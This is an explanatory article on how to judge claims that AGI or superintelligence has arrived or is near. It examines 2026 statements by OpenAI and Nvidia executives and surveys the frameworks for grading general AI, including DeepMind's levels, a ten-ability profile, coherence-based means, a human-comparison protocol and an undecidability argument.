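# How to assess claims that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence is imminent

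## What a claim that general AI is near or here asserts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, unlike a program that does one thing, such as play chess. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Several AI companies have made AGI their stated goal, and by 2026 some executives were publicly saying that it had arrived. The field has no agreed definition of AGI or test for it, so two people can agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

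### The statements of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios (2026) reported both remarks in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

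Brockman hedged most of his statements that day. He said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). His most direct statement was "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*). But he left it to readers to decide whether the model qualified (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

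He was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said "we're into the AGI era now", but left open whether the model that would "cross most people's AGI threshold" was the previous one, Astra or the next. OpenAI's written announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, makes no such claim and uses "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks.

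Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, made the claim without qualification. On Sunday 6 September he wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, treated this as a plain declaration that Astra, which OpenAI trained on Nvidia chips, had reached AGI. The context was commercial. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Huang was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and who had just called the town "the birthplace of AGI". The rest of Huang's post gave the number of Nvidia chips behind the model and the number coming next.

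Huang had announced AGI before. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang said that by that measure AGI had already been achieved (Fortune, 2026). On a later earnings call, TechSpot noted, he dismissed the milestone as senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. If AGI was here in March, Astra cannot have brought it in September, unless Huang had changed what he meant by the term.

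Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that AGI is near while also calling the term poorly defined, which makes it hard to tell what he thinks is near. In January 2025 he called AGI "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. Earlier in 2026 he said that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, was near the threshold, according to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. He later called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). AInauten, a digest of the Guardian's coverage, places those remarks only days before the launch.

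### From a research banner to a contract clause

Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* traces the term to a small group of researchers who kept working through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when the field was at a low point. Ben Goertzel, one of them, recalls that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered a crank. The group wanted the field to be ambitious again and fully expected machines to surpass humans in time. They saw no special importance in human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point".

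OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes this definition in connection with the Astra launch. OpenAI has also used a looser definition, AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". In covering the launch, The Next Web attributed the looser definition to the charter, and Forlini paraphrased the economic one with "all" in place of "most". The change from "most" to "all" matters because a system that outperformed people at 60% of paid work would meet the charter's definition but fall far short of Forlini's paraphrase.

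For some years, money also depended on whether OpenAI declared AGI. Under a clause in its agreement with Microsoft, a declaration by OpenAI's nonprofit board would have restricted Microsoft's access to later technology. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and was reportedly pushing to remove the clause, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune also relayed a report that people inside OpenAI had argued over whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress might make it harder to declare AGI later. The clause seems to have been gone by the time of the Astra interview, in which Stratechery's interviewer said he thought AGI was finally out of the Microsoft agreement and Brockman did not correct him.

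### Generality and level of performance

Much of the disagreement comes from using one term for both generality, the range of tasks a system can take on, and level, how well it does them. A pocket calculator is far better than any human at arithmetic but can do nothing else, so its level is superhuman and its generality is close to zero. The first large language models (programs trained on text to produce text) had high generality and a low level, since they would attempt almost anything a user typed but were barely articulate. Both examples are Musser's.

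Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University built on this distinction in a 2023 essay arguing that AGI was already here. A chess engine trains on chess and learns only to play chess. A language model also trains on a single task, predicting the next word, but to do that well across every kind of text, it has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world. The models of 2023 could therefore do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it also gains much broader abilities.

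One objection is that language is only one faculty among several in humans, since people who lose their language after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models do not separate language from reasoning so cleanly, and that they can now use other software for tasks they do poorly.

This is a strong argument about generality, but it barely addresses level of performance. Being able to ask a model anything shows how many tasks it will attempt, but a system that attempts everything and does most of it badly does not match humans at a wide range of tasks. Anyone who accepts the argument should also find the September statements odd, because it implies that AGI arrived years before Astra and that Abilene was not its birthplace.

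Other pioneers of the field deny that today's systems are general at all. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness holds that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. His standard concerns how a system gets its abilities, which a definition based on performance leaves out. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. This objection is weaker than it first appears, because human-level AI only has to match people, while superintelligence has to exceed them. A list of things that Goertzel can do and Astra cannot would count against the model. He also says that it lacks a creative spark, which would belong on that list but is hard to test.

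### How a frontier model is built, run and tested

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Its training begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next fragment of text across a very large collection of writing, and software adjusts its weights, the model's internal numbers, to reduce the errors. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI says it used both to build Astra, together with alignment work, which aims to make a model do what its users intend. Brockman would not discuss the architecture. OpenAI did disclose that pre-training used more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips on which such models run. It also disclosed, as Axios reported, that other models played a significant part in supervising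 the training.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. To turn the model into an agent, engineers place it in a loop. The model receives an instruction and perhaps an image of a screen, and produces an action such as a click or a command. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The software around the model, called the harness, controls what information the model receives, what is kept for later and which actions the model can take. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so long tasks need some form of memory. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra keeps written notes from one context window to the next and can search the earlier ones.

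People disagree about whether an AI system that keeps notes is learning. Continual learning, in the stricter sense, means lasting improvement from experience after training, without a new training run. Brockman told Stratechery that whether memory sits in the weights or on a "scratchpad" is a detail, so long as the system learns from its user and adapts. Many critics of AGI claims think the difference matters a great deal.

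Most published evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A score depends on both the model and its harness. On ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra's score changed by more than 35 percentage points when the harness changed. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score close to the maximum, so their scores no longer distinguish them.

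### What a claim has to fill in

"AGI is here" leaves out seven things that anyone would need to know to check it. The table lists them and shows how much of this information the two Astra statements provided.

| Part of the claim | Brockman | Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Which system | Astra, or possibly the model before or after it | Astra |
| Which definition | None fixed; people have their own | None |
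| What threshold | "Most people's" | None |
| What date | About now, as judged in a couple of years | By 6 September 2026 |
| What evidence | Computer use and benchmark scores | A timeline of OpenAI models and a count of chips |
| Who judges | Each reader | Huang |
| What the speaker stands to gain | Customers and investors for OpenAI | Chip sales, and the value of Nvidia's stake in OpenAI |

The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), likewise found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

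Naming the system is not entirely straightforward. The Astra that most customers received refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks that the model could perform in tests without its production safeguards, so "Astra" refers to at least two systems with different abilities. The AGI Society also rightly warns against crediting one system with what several did together. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proposed proof and that Astra had formalised and verified it. Outside experts had not yet checked it when the AGI Society wrote.

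The statements are least specific about definition and threshold. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, responded to the phrase "generally smarter than humans" in Information Age by asking which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools or memory. The charter's wording is also ambiguous, because "most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and these would give different answers. Johnson also asked why economic value should set the bar for general intelligence.

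Brockman came nearest to a criterion when he told Stratechery that the real question is whether a system operates as one would expect of "a real AI", one that can learn and adapt to a person's needs. This standard differs from both of OpenAI's definitions, and nobody could score a system against it. Earlier in the interview, he had praised Alan Turing for seeing in 1950 that "intelligent" was not well defined and proposing a test instead. A survey could at least settle a claim about "most people's AGI threshold", since that is a claim about opinion, but Brockman cited none.

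The Microsoft clause once left the decision about whether AGI had been reached to OpenAI's own board, which had a stake in the outcome. Nobody has taken over that role. The Next Web notes that no regulator certifies AGI, and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubts that a single test for it will ever exist.

The speakers' interests are easier to establish. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026 and sells it chips. Ramón López de Mántaras, a veteran Spanish AI researcher, argues in *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"* that the OpenAI statements are a marketing strategy to attract venture capital. He may be right about the motive, but a motive does not make a statement false. It is a reason to want evidence from someone with no stake in the claim. Critics have stakes too. Gary Marcus, who replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions",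 has a bet running on ten requirements for AGI. The consultancy Forrester says in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of them look more like superintelligence.

### Arrival, imminence and superintelligence

Evidence can settle a claim that general AI is already here now, provided the speaker fixes the definition before looking at the results. Settling it requires results from a named system, in a form that outsiders can use, and people who look for failures. Walsh confidently predicts that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. How much such a failure would matter depends on the definition. If AGI must match every human cognitive ability, one failure refutes the claim. If it must outperform people at most economically valuable work, a failure matters only if it interferes with paid work.

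A claim that general AI is near is a forecast. In April 2026 Brockman said that the question of how far text models could go had been answered: "it is going to go to AGI". Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* gives no date for this, and without a date the prediction can never be proved wrong. Altman's "very close" has the same problem to a lesser degree. A usable forecast gives a date and a probability, and rests on a measured trend and some reason to expect it to continue. Until the date comes, an outsider can check only the trend, the reasoning and the forecaster's past record. Impressive results from a current model help, but they do not show how much work remains or whether it is harder than the work already done.

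Superintelligence claims set the highest bar, but speakers often word them in ways that lower it. In September 2025 Altman said he would be very surprised if 2030 came without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do", as Fortune (2025) reported. The prediction usefully includes a date, but pocket calculators already do things that we cannot, so the second half of the condition, taken literally, has been met. A real test would compare a system with the best people in each field, across nearly all fields. Systems tend to reach the top scores on exams written by humans before those exams can show a large lead. Problems that no human has solved but whose answers people can check avoid this difficulty. Mathematics has many such problems, so a correct proof of a famous open one is strong evidence of a system's level in mathematics, but many other kinds of work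 have no equally quick and decisive check.

People easily confuse the three kinds of claim in conversation. Agüera y Arcas observes that many people who say "AGI" now mean what he would call ASI, or something about consciousness. A listener may then take "AGI has arrived" to mean that a machine can outthink everyone, when the speaker could defend only the claim that a language model will attempt most tasks. Concluding that superintelligence will soon follow AGI requires a further argument about how fast progress would continue, and neither Brockman nor Huang gave one in these statements.

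## Levels and ability profiles for grading general AI

A speaker can prevent that confusion by stating how wide a range of tasks a system handles and how well it handles them. Researchers have built ladders for this purpose, which place each system on one of several ordered levels, and profiles, which score it separately on several abilities, such as memory or vision. An evaluator can combine a profile's scores or keep them separate.

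### Levels of AGI

The best-known scale comes from *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The paper grades a system's performance against that of people and records its generality separately, as either narrow or general. The examples in the grid are from the paper and date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
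| 0: No AI | Not graded | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly (spelling and grammar), DALL-E 2 (images) | Not yet achieved |
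| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | Superintelligence, not yet achieved |

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists some of the choices behind the grid. Morris and colleagues grade what a system can do and ignore how it does it. In their view, physical abilities make a system more general, but a system can be general without them. They also want to test systems on tasks that have social, economic or artistic value outside the laboratory.

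A general system moves from Emerging to Competent when it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of a wide range of tasks. A test of translation from Korean to Finnish, for example, compares the system with people who can translate between those languages, because the median adult would score zero. Competent is the level closest to what most people have meant by AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, report that the systems of about 2024 were still Emerging on this scale.

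Nobody can look up the level of a newer model such as GPT-6 Astra. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that Morris and colleagues described what a suitable set of tests would need but did not supply one. Whoever picks the tasks and decides how many count as "most" has a lot of influence over the rating.

The two columns are also too crude to classify a system that excels at law, medicine and programming but can do little else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) instead adds cells between the columns for "specialized generalists", which are expert in some fields and weaker elsewhere. The paper's first examples are medical systems such as Med-Gemini.

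### OpenAI's five levels and the order of the rungs

OpenAI presented its own ladder to staff in July 2024. It sorts systems by the kind of work they do:

1. Chatbots hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools.
3. Agents act on a user's behalf, for days if necessary.
4. Innovators help to invent things.
5. Organizations do the work of an entire organization.

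The company put itself on level 1 at the time and thought it was close to level 2.

OpenAI's ladder sets no numerical thresholds. It leaves open how often an agent may fail and whether one useful invention is enough to make a system an innovator, so OpenAI can decide for itself when it has moved up. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical thresholds instead. To reach its level 1, a system must, among other things, use at least three tools and succeed at least 60% of the time when conditions change slightly. "Full AGI" at level 4 requires parity with human professionals in every family of tasks, at a cost competitive with that of a team of experts. But one of the conditions is a minimum rate of improvement per unit of resources, and the paper only requires that this minimum be above zero and published in advance, so whoever sets it can make the condition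 easy to meet.

DeepMind's levels are ordered by definition, because a system that beats 99% of skilled adults also beats 90% of them, although a new model could skip several levels at once. The definitions of OpenAI's levels do not require a system at one level to have the abilities of the levels below. If the proposed Navier–Stokes proof holds, the internal model that produced it did an innovator's work, whether or not it could also carry out a week-long task. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists several powerful kinds of AI that could come before or after AGI, including "recursive AI", which carries out all of AI research and development without people. A system's failure at a middle level is therefore weak evidence that the higher levels are far away.

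### Ten abilities and one percentage

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill in using them. The 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the critic Gary Marcus. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and working out which scores rise and fall together. The theory groups narrow abilities into broad ones, and most major intelligence tests now follow it.

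The framework has ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
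| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip under several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a route to the middle of a pictured maze | 0 | 4 |
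| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; pick out a wrong note | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text or react to a signal quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and leave people to grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. They usually treat a high score on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient, because a dataset rarely covers everything a task involves. A developer may also have trained on similar questions, and rewording the test questions is one way to catch this. Letting graders choose the tests should help the framework outlast any single benchmark, but two graders can arrive at different totals.

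GPT-5's zero for memory storage means it kept nothing useful from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers mask this weakness with very long context windows, and they expect this workaround to fail on work lasting days or weeks. Still, their test items check only whether a system remembers, so written notes like those Astra keeps in Codex might earn some points.

The published scores stop at GPT-5, so 57% is not an estimate for Astra. Hendrycks and colleagues considered a score of 100% unlikely within a year of their paper. That score would require mastery of everything on the list, which is more than a university degree guarantees. They acknowledge that their examples are all in English, that they leave out physical skills, and that other weights would be reasonable. Their most important warning is that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory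 storage, which would leave it with a form of amnesia.

### Combining uneven scores

An arithmetic mean lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 81%, which looks close to human level. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so the single zero makes it zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these two means as points on a continuous scale. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalized mean is

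M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more, and as p falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. The table applies the formula to the example above and to a system whose weakest ability is at 30%.

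| p | Nine abilities at 90%, one at zero | Nine abilities at 90%, one at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 81% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 83% |
| 0 (geometric) | 0% | 81% |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0% | 75% |

Fourati's measure, AGI_AUC (for "area under the curve"), is the average of M(p) over all p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% rather than 27%, and GPT-5 scores 24% rather than 58%. The 58% is one percentage point higher than GPT-5's total in Hendrycks and colleagues' table.

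As an intermediate result, Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but the true value is zero because GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage. The 16% comes from replacing each zero with a millionth of the full score, which Fourati does because the formula breaks down at zero when p is negative. With a thousandth instead, the geometric mean would be about 31%, and with a trillionth about 4%. AGI_AUC is much less sensitive to this choice and would still be about 22% with an exact zero.

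Whether one zero should count for so much is a harder question. Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another, so the weakest limits the whole system, and Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point by comparing a mind to an engine with defective parts. But if one zero counts for that much, the result depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. When Fourati also uses the geometric mean within each ability, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning drops from 70% to 5%, because it gets a zero for working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, a component worth one point in ten. Adding subtests makes a zero more likely. The importance of a gap also depends on the task, since a system that forgets everything overnight could still prove a theorem in an afternoon.

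Fourati offers some support for the lower numbers from other benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4 scored 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark, close to its 7%. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things and other benchmarks would have given different numbers.

The measure is more useful for showing where improvement would matter. Fourati describes a hypothetical "GPT-6?" that matches GPT-5 except that its memory storage score is 30% instead of zero. The arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, to 61%, while the geometric mean would rise to about 55%. The name is a coincidence, and the profile does not measure Astra. Someone arguing that Astra is far more general than GPT-5 would do best to start with Astra's memory.

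### Comparing systems with a sample of people

A score of 57% does not show how many people would do better. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a second framework from Google DeepMind that Morris co-wrote, proposes grading AI against measured human results. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the others.

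The list differs from the CHC-based one in ways that would change a total score. Mathematics, GPT-5's joint best ability, no longer counts for a tenth of the score on its own. Learning, attention and social cognition are each separate categories. Speed is left out because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, although Burnell and colleagues would still measure it separately.

Their protocol has three stages:

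1. Evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no developer can train on them, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and the same tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education.
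3. For each faculty, evaluators work out what percentage of the people the system outperformed, and how uncertain that figure is.

A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real work. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. This second standard is stricter than it sounds, because few people are above the median at everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would meet it. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is larger, but still well below half.

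Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. They acknowledge that a model will then seem to become more intelligent when someone improves its harness. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a history quiz tests its ability to search rather than its memory.

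The framework is still a plan and cannot yet be used to settle a claim about any actual model. The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Whether human tests work for machines

Psychologists can infer something about a person's other abilities from how well they repeat a string of digits, because decades of data connect the two. No such data exists for machines. Aguilera Briones points out that a standardised human test lets different examiners repeat the same procedure, but that this does not prove the test measures the same property in an AI system.

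Abilities that go together in people can be separate in language models, as spelling shows. These models receive text as tokens, which are chunks of words turned into numbers, so they do not see individual letters as a reader does. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 full marks for writing and none for recognising letters, a combination that would be very unusual in an adult. This problem is less serious where a test checks the ability directly. If a system cannot recall today's shopping list tomorrow, it has failed to store the list, whatever its internal workings.

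The larger assumption behind human testing is that abilities are correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. Researchers can look for such a factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation among test-takers. In people, this combination typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation.

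*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied the same analysis to the scores of 39 language models on 14 benchmarks. Only 19 models had scores on all five core benchmarks. Among those, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than in people, partly because newer models are better at everything. Removing the trend over time lowered the figure to 77%.

The "fall" in the title is less certain. On a set of four benchmarks, the factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024. Krakauer links the drop to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering, and sees it as a sign of growing specialisation. But the later group contains only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. When he added models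 to a single pool in order of release, the factor stayed above 90% throughout. Benchmark saturation may also have contributed to the drop.

Even with a strong general factor, an evaluator could not test a few abilities and infer the rest. The five core benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, but none tests hearing or memory from one day to the next. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage.

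Krakauer goes further and argues that if models were approaching AGI, a single general factor should explain more and more of their performance. This does not follow if AGI means matching humans across a wide range of tasks, because a general factor describes how systems differ from one another. If every model did every task perfectly, all of them would be general, but there would be no general factor because there would be no differences to analyse.

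### Who sets the threshold

Because there are several frameworks, a speaker can choose the one that gives the answer they want. Aguilera Briones grades definitions of AGI on how well each would serve for a public ruling on whether a system qualifies, marking each high, partial or low on five criteria. The table gives the marks for five types of definition, including François Chollet's, which measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills.

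| Type of definition | Can be tested | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear standard of comparison | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats humans at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Does most paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten CHC abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
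| Learning new skills efficiently | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

There is deliberately no total. Aguilera Briones then tests a typical arrival claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the loosest definition could support it. *Levels of AGI* put the systems at Emerging, and they did not qualify as AGI under the ten-ability profile or Chollet's standard. The economic definition could not be applied without evidence about how much human labour AI had replaced. The claim uses the same benchmark as the demanding ten-ability definition, a well-educated adult, but requires superiority only on tasks that the speaker selects.

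A separate audit of control over the definition records who wrote it, who can change it, who certifies that a system has met it, who gains from a particular verdict, and whether outsiders can check or appeal the verdict.

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft shows how these arrangements can change. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI, which OpenAI had previously been able to make alone. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and cut the link between the remaining payments and technological milestones. The public documents do not include the reasons for these later changes or indicate whether the panel still has a role. The two companies could renegotiate the threshold when it no longer suited them, but a government that had written the same threshold into law would have had no say in the renegotiation.

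The grades need caution because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and no one has yet tested whether a second scorer would get the same results. The audit questions are more dependable than the grades because anyone can check the answers against public documents.

### What the undecidability theorem rules out

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, claims to prove that no computable procedure can certify AGI. The argument treats AGI as a relation, AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), between a system A, a set of possible tasks T, the probability μ of meeting each task, a scoring rule Π, and a budget B of time, computing power and other resources. To count as AGI, a system has to satisfy nine conditions, including breadth, learning within a task, robustness and accurate confidence in its own success. Breadth means reaching a set score on all but a small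 fraction of the tasks drawn from μ.

Majumdar then applies Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science. It states that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Since AGI in this sense is a property of behaviour, Majumdar concludes that no certifier can correctly judge every possible system from its description. The same would hold for an AI system that tried to certify itself or its successors.

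This rules out a universal and infallible AGI detector, but nobody needs one to make or check a claim about Astra. Computer scientists cannot write a program that decides for every program whether it will ever stop, but they regularly prove that particular programs do. Similarly, an evaluator can test one named system, reach a conclusion with a stated margin of error, and answer "unclear" when the evidence is poor. Self-improvement does not need perfect certificates either, since developers already choose new models using imperfect tests.

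The proof also has a major gap. It relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's systems have to stay within a budget. If the list of tasks is finite and every attempt has a time limit, an evaluator could in principle test a system on every task.

Majumdar's simpler results are more useful in practice. The same system can qualify under one mix of tasks and fail under another, so a claim that does not specify the mix is incomplete. Majumdar also proves that if a system fails at any task, making that task common enough will break the breadth condition. The theorem as stated requires the change in the mix to exceed the failure rate that the definition tolerates, although Majumdar describes the necessary change as arbitrarily small. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks, the theorem guarantees this result only for shifts of more than 5%.

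Once someone has fixed the tasks and the scoring, a random sample of 1,000 tasks, each scored as a pass or a fail, gives a system's success rate to within about three percentage points with 95% confidence, provided nobody has tuned the system to the sample. If the system has adapted to the tasks used to measure it, Majumdar's bound says that the expected gap between its measured and true average scores is at most √(2I/n), where n is the number of tasks and I measures how much information about those tasks the system has absorbed. With 1,000 tasks, the expected gap could be as large as 10 percentage points if I is 5, and 20 points if I is 20. This is why Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to keep their tasks private.

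## Multimodal models and world models as stages

Levels and profiles grade a system by its results, while stages divide the path to general AI by what a system learns from and acts on. In the usual sequence, AI begins with text and moves on to multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data, such as text, images, sound and video. It then gains a world model, which predicts how an environment will change, and finally acts in the physical world through a robot. Anyone who accepts this sequence can reject a claim that general AI has arrived by pointing to a later stage the system has not reached, so it matters whether the stages depend on one another.

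### An order or a list of ingredients

Fang Han, who runs the Chinese company Kunlun Tech, declared 2026 "the first year of world models" at a conference in July. The company's press release, *The First Year of World Models* (2026), presents this as a second phase, in which AI goes from generating content to understanding the physical world. These phases describe the order in which companies take up problems, which need not be the order in which a machine has to solve them.

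*Embodied AI* (2025), a survey of AI with a body, also describes a move from one kind of data to several, but it treats the stages more as components. A language model splits an instruction into steps, and a multimodal model connects what a robot perceives to how it moves.

People at Google DeepMind give two reasons for treating world models as a step toward AGI. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, said that a truly general AI "clearly needs to understand the physical world", according to TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025). On this view, the finished system would include a world model. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, call world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" because they can supply endless simulated environments for training agents. An agent trained this way might not contain a world model itself.

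Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, considers world models necessary but wants researchers to stop working on language models, so he does not see text as the first stage. Keep the Future Human, an essay on AI policy, lists embodied intelligence and multi-sense processing as separate human capabilities without making one depend on the other.

Existing systems are evidence that these stages do not have to occur in a fixed order. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from video without any text, and its developers attached a language model afterwards. LeWorldModel, a small system from 2026, learned to predict the results of actions from images and has never processed text. The stages are better treated as a list of components. A definition of AGI can require any of them, but the absence of one does not show that the others are far away.

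### How one model handles several kinds of data

A neural network computes with numbers, so software first has to turn each kind of data into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Text is split into tokens, and each token gets a vector. Software cuts an image into small squares, and a part of the network called the encoder turns each square into a vector. Video adds a time dimension, so V-JEPA 2 cuts a clip into blocks 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames long. Sound can be cut into short slices. Once everything is a sequence of vectors, the network can relate a word to a square of an image just as it relates two words. A decoder then turns the output vectors back into words, pixels or sound.

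Developers have joined these pieces in several ways. In an early method, they train one encoder for images and another for text, adjusting both until a picture and its caption have similar vectors. They can also train a language model to use the output of an encoder that is already trained. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) did this in *V-JEPA 2* with a language model of about 8 billion weights.

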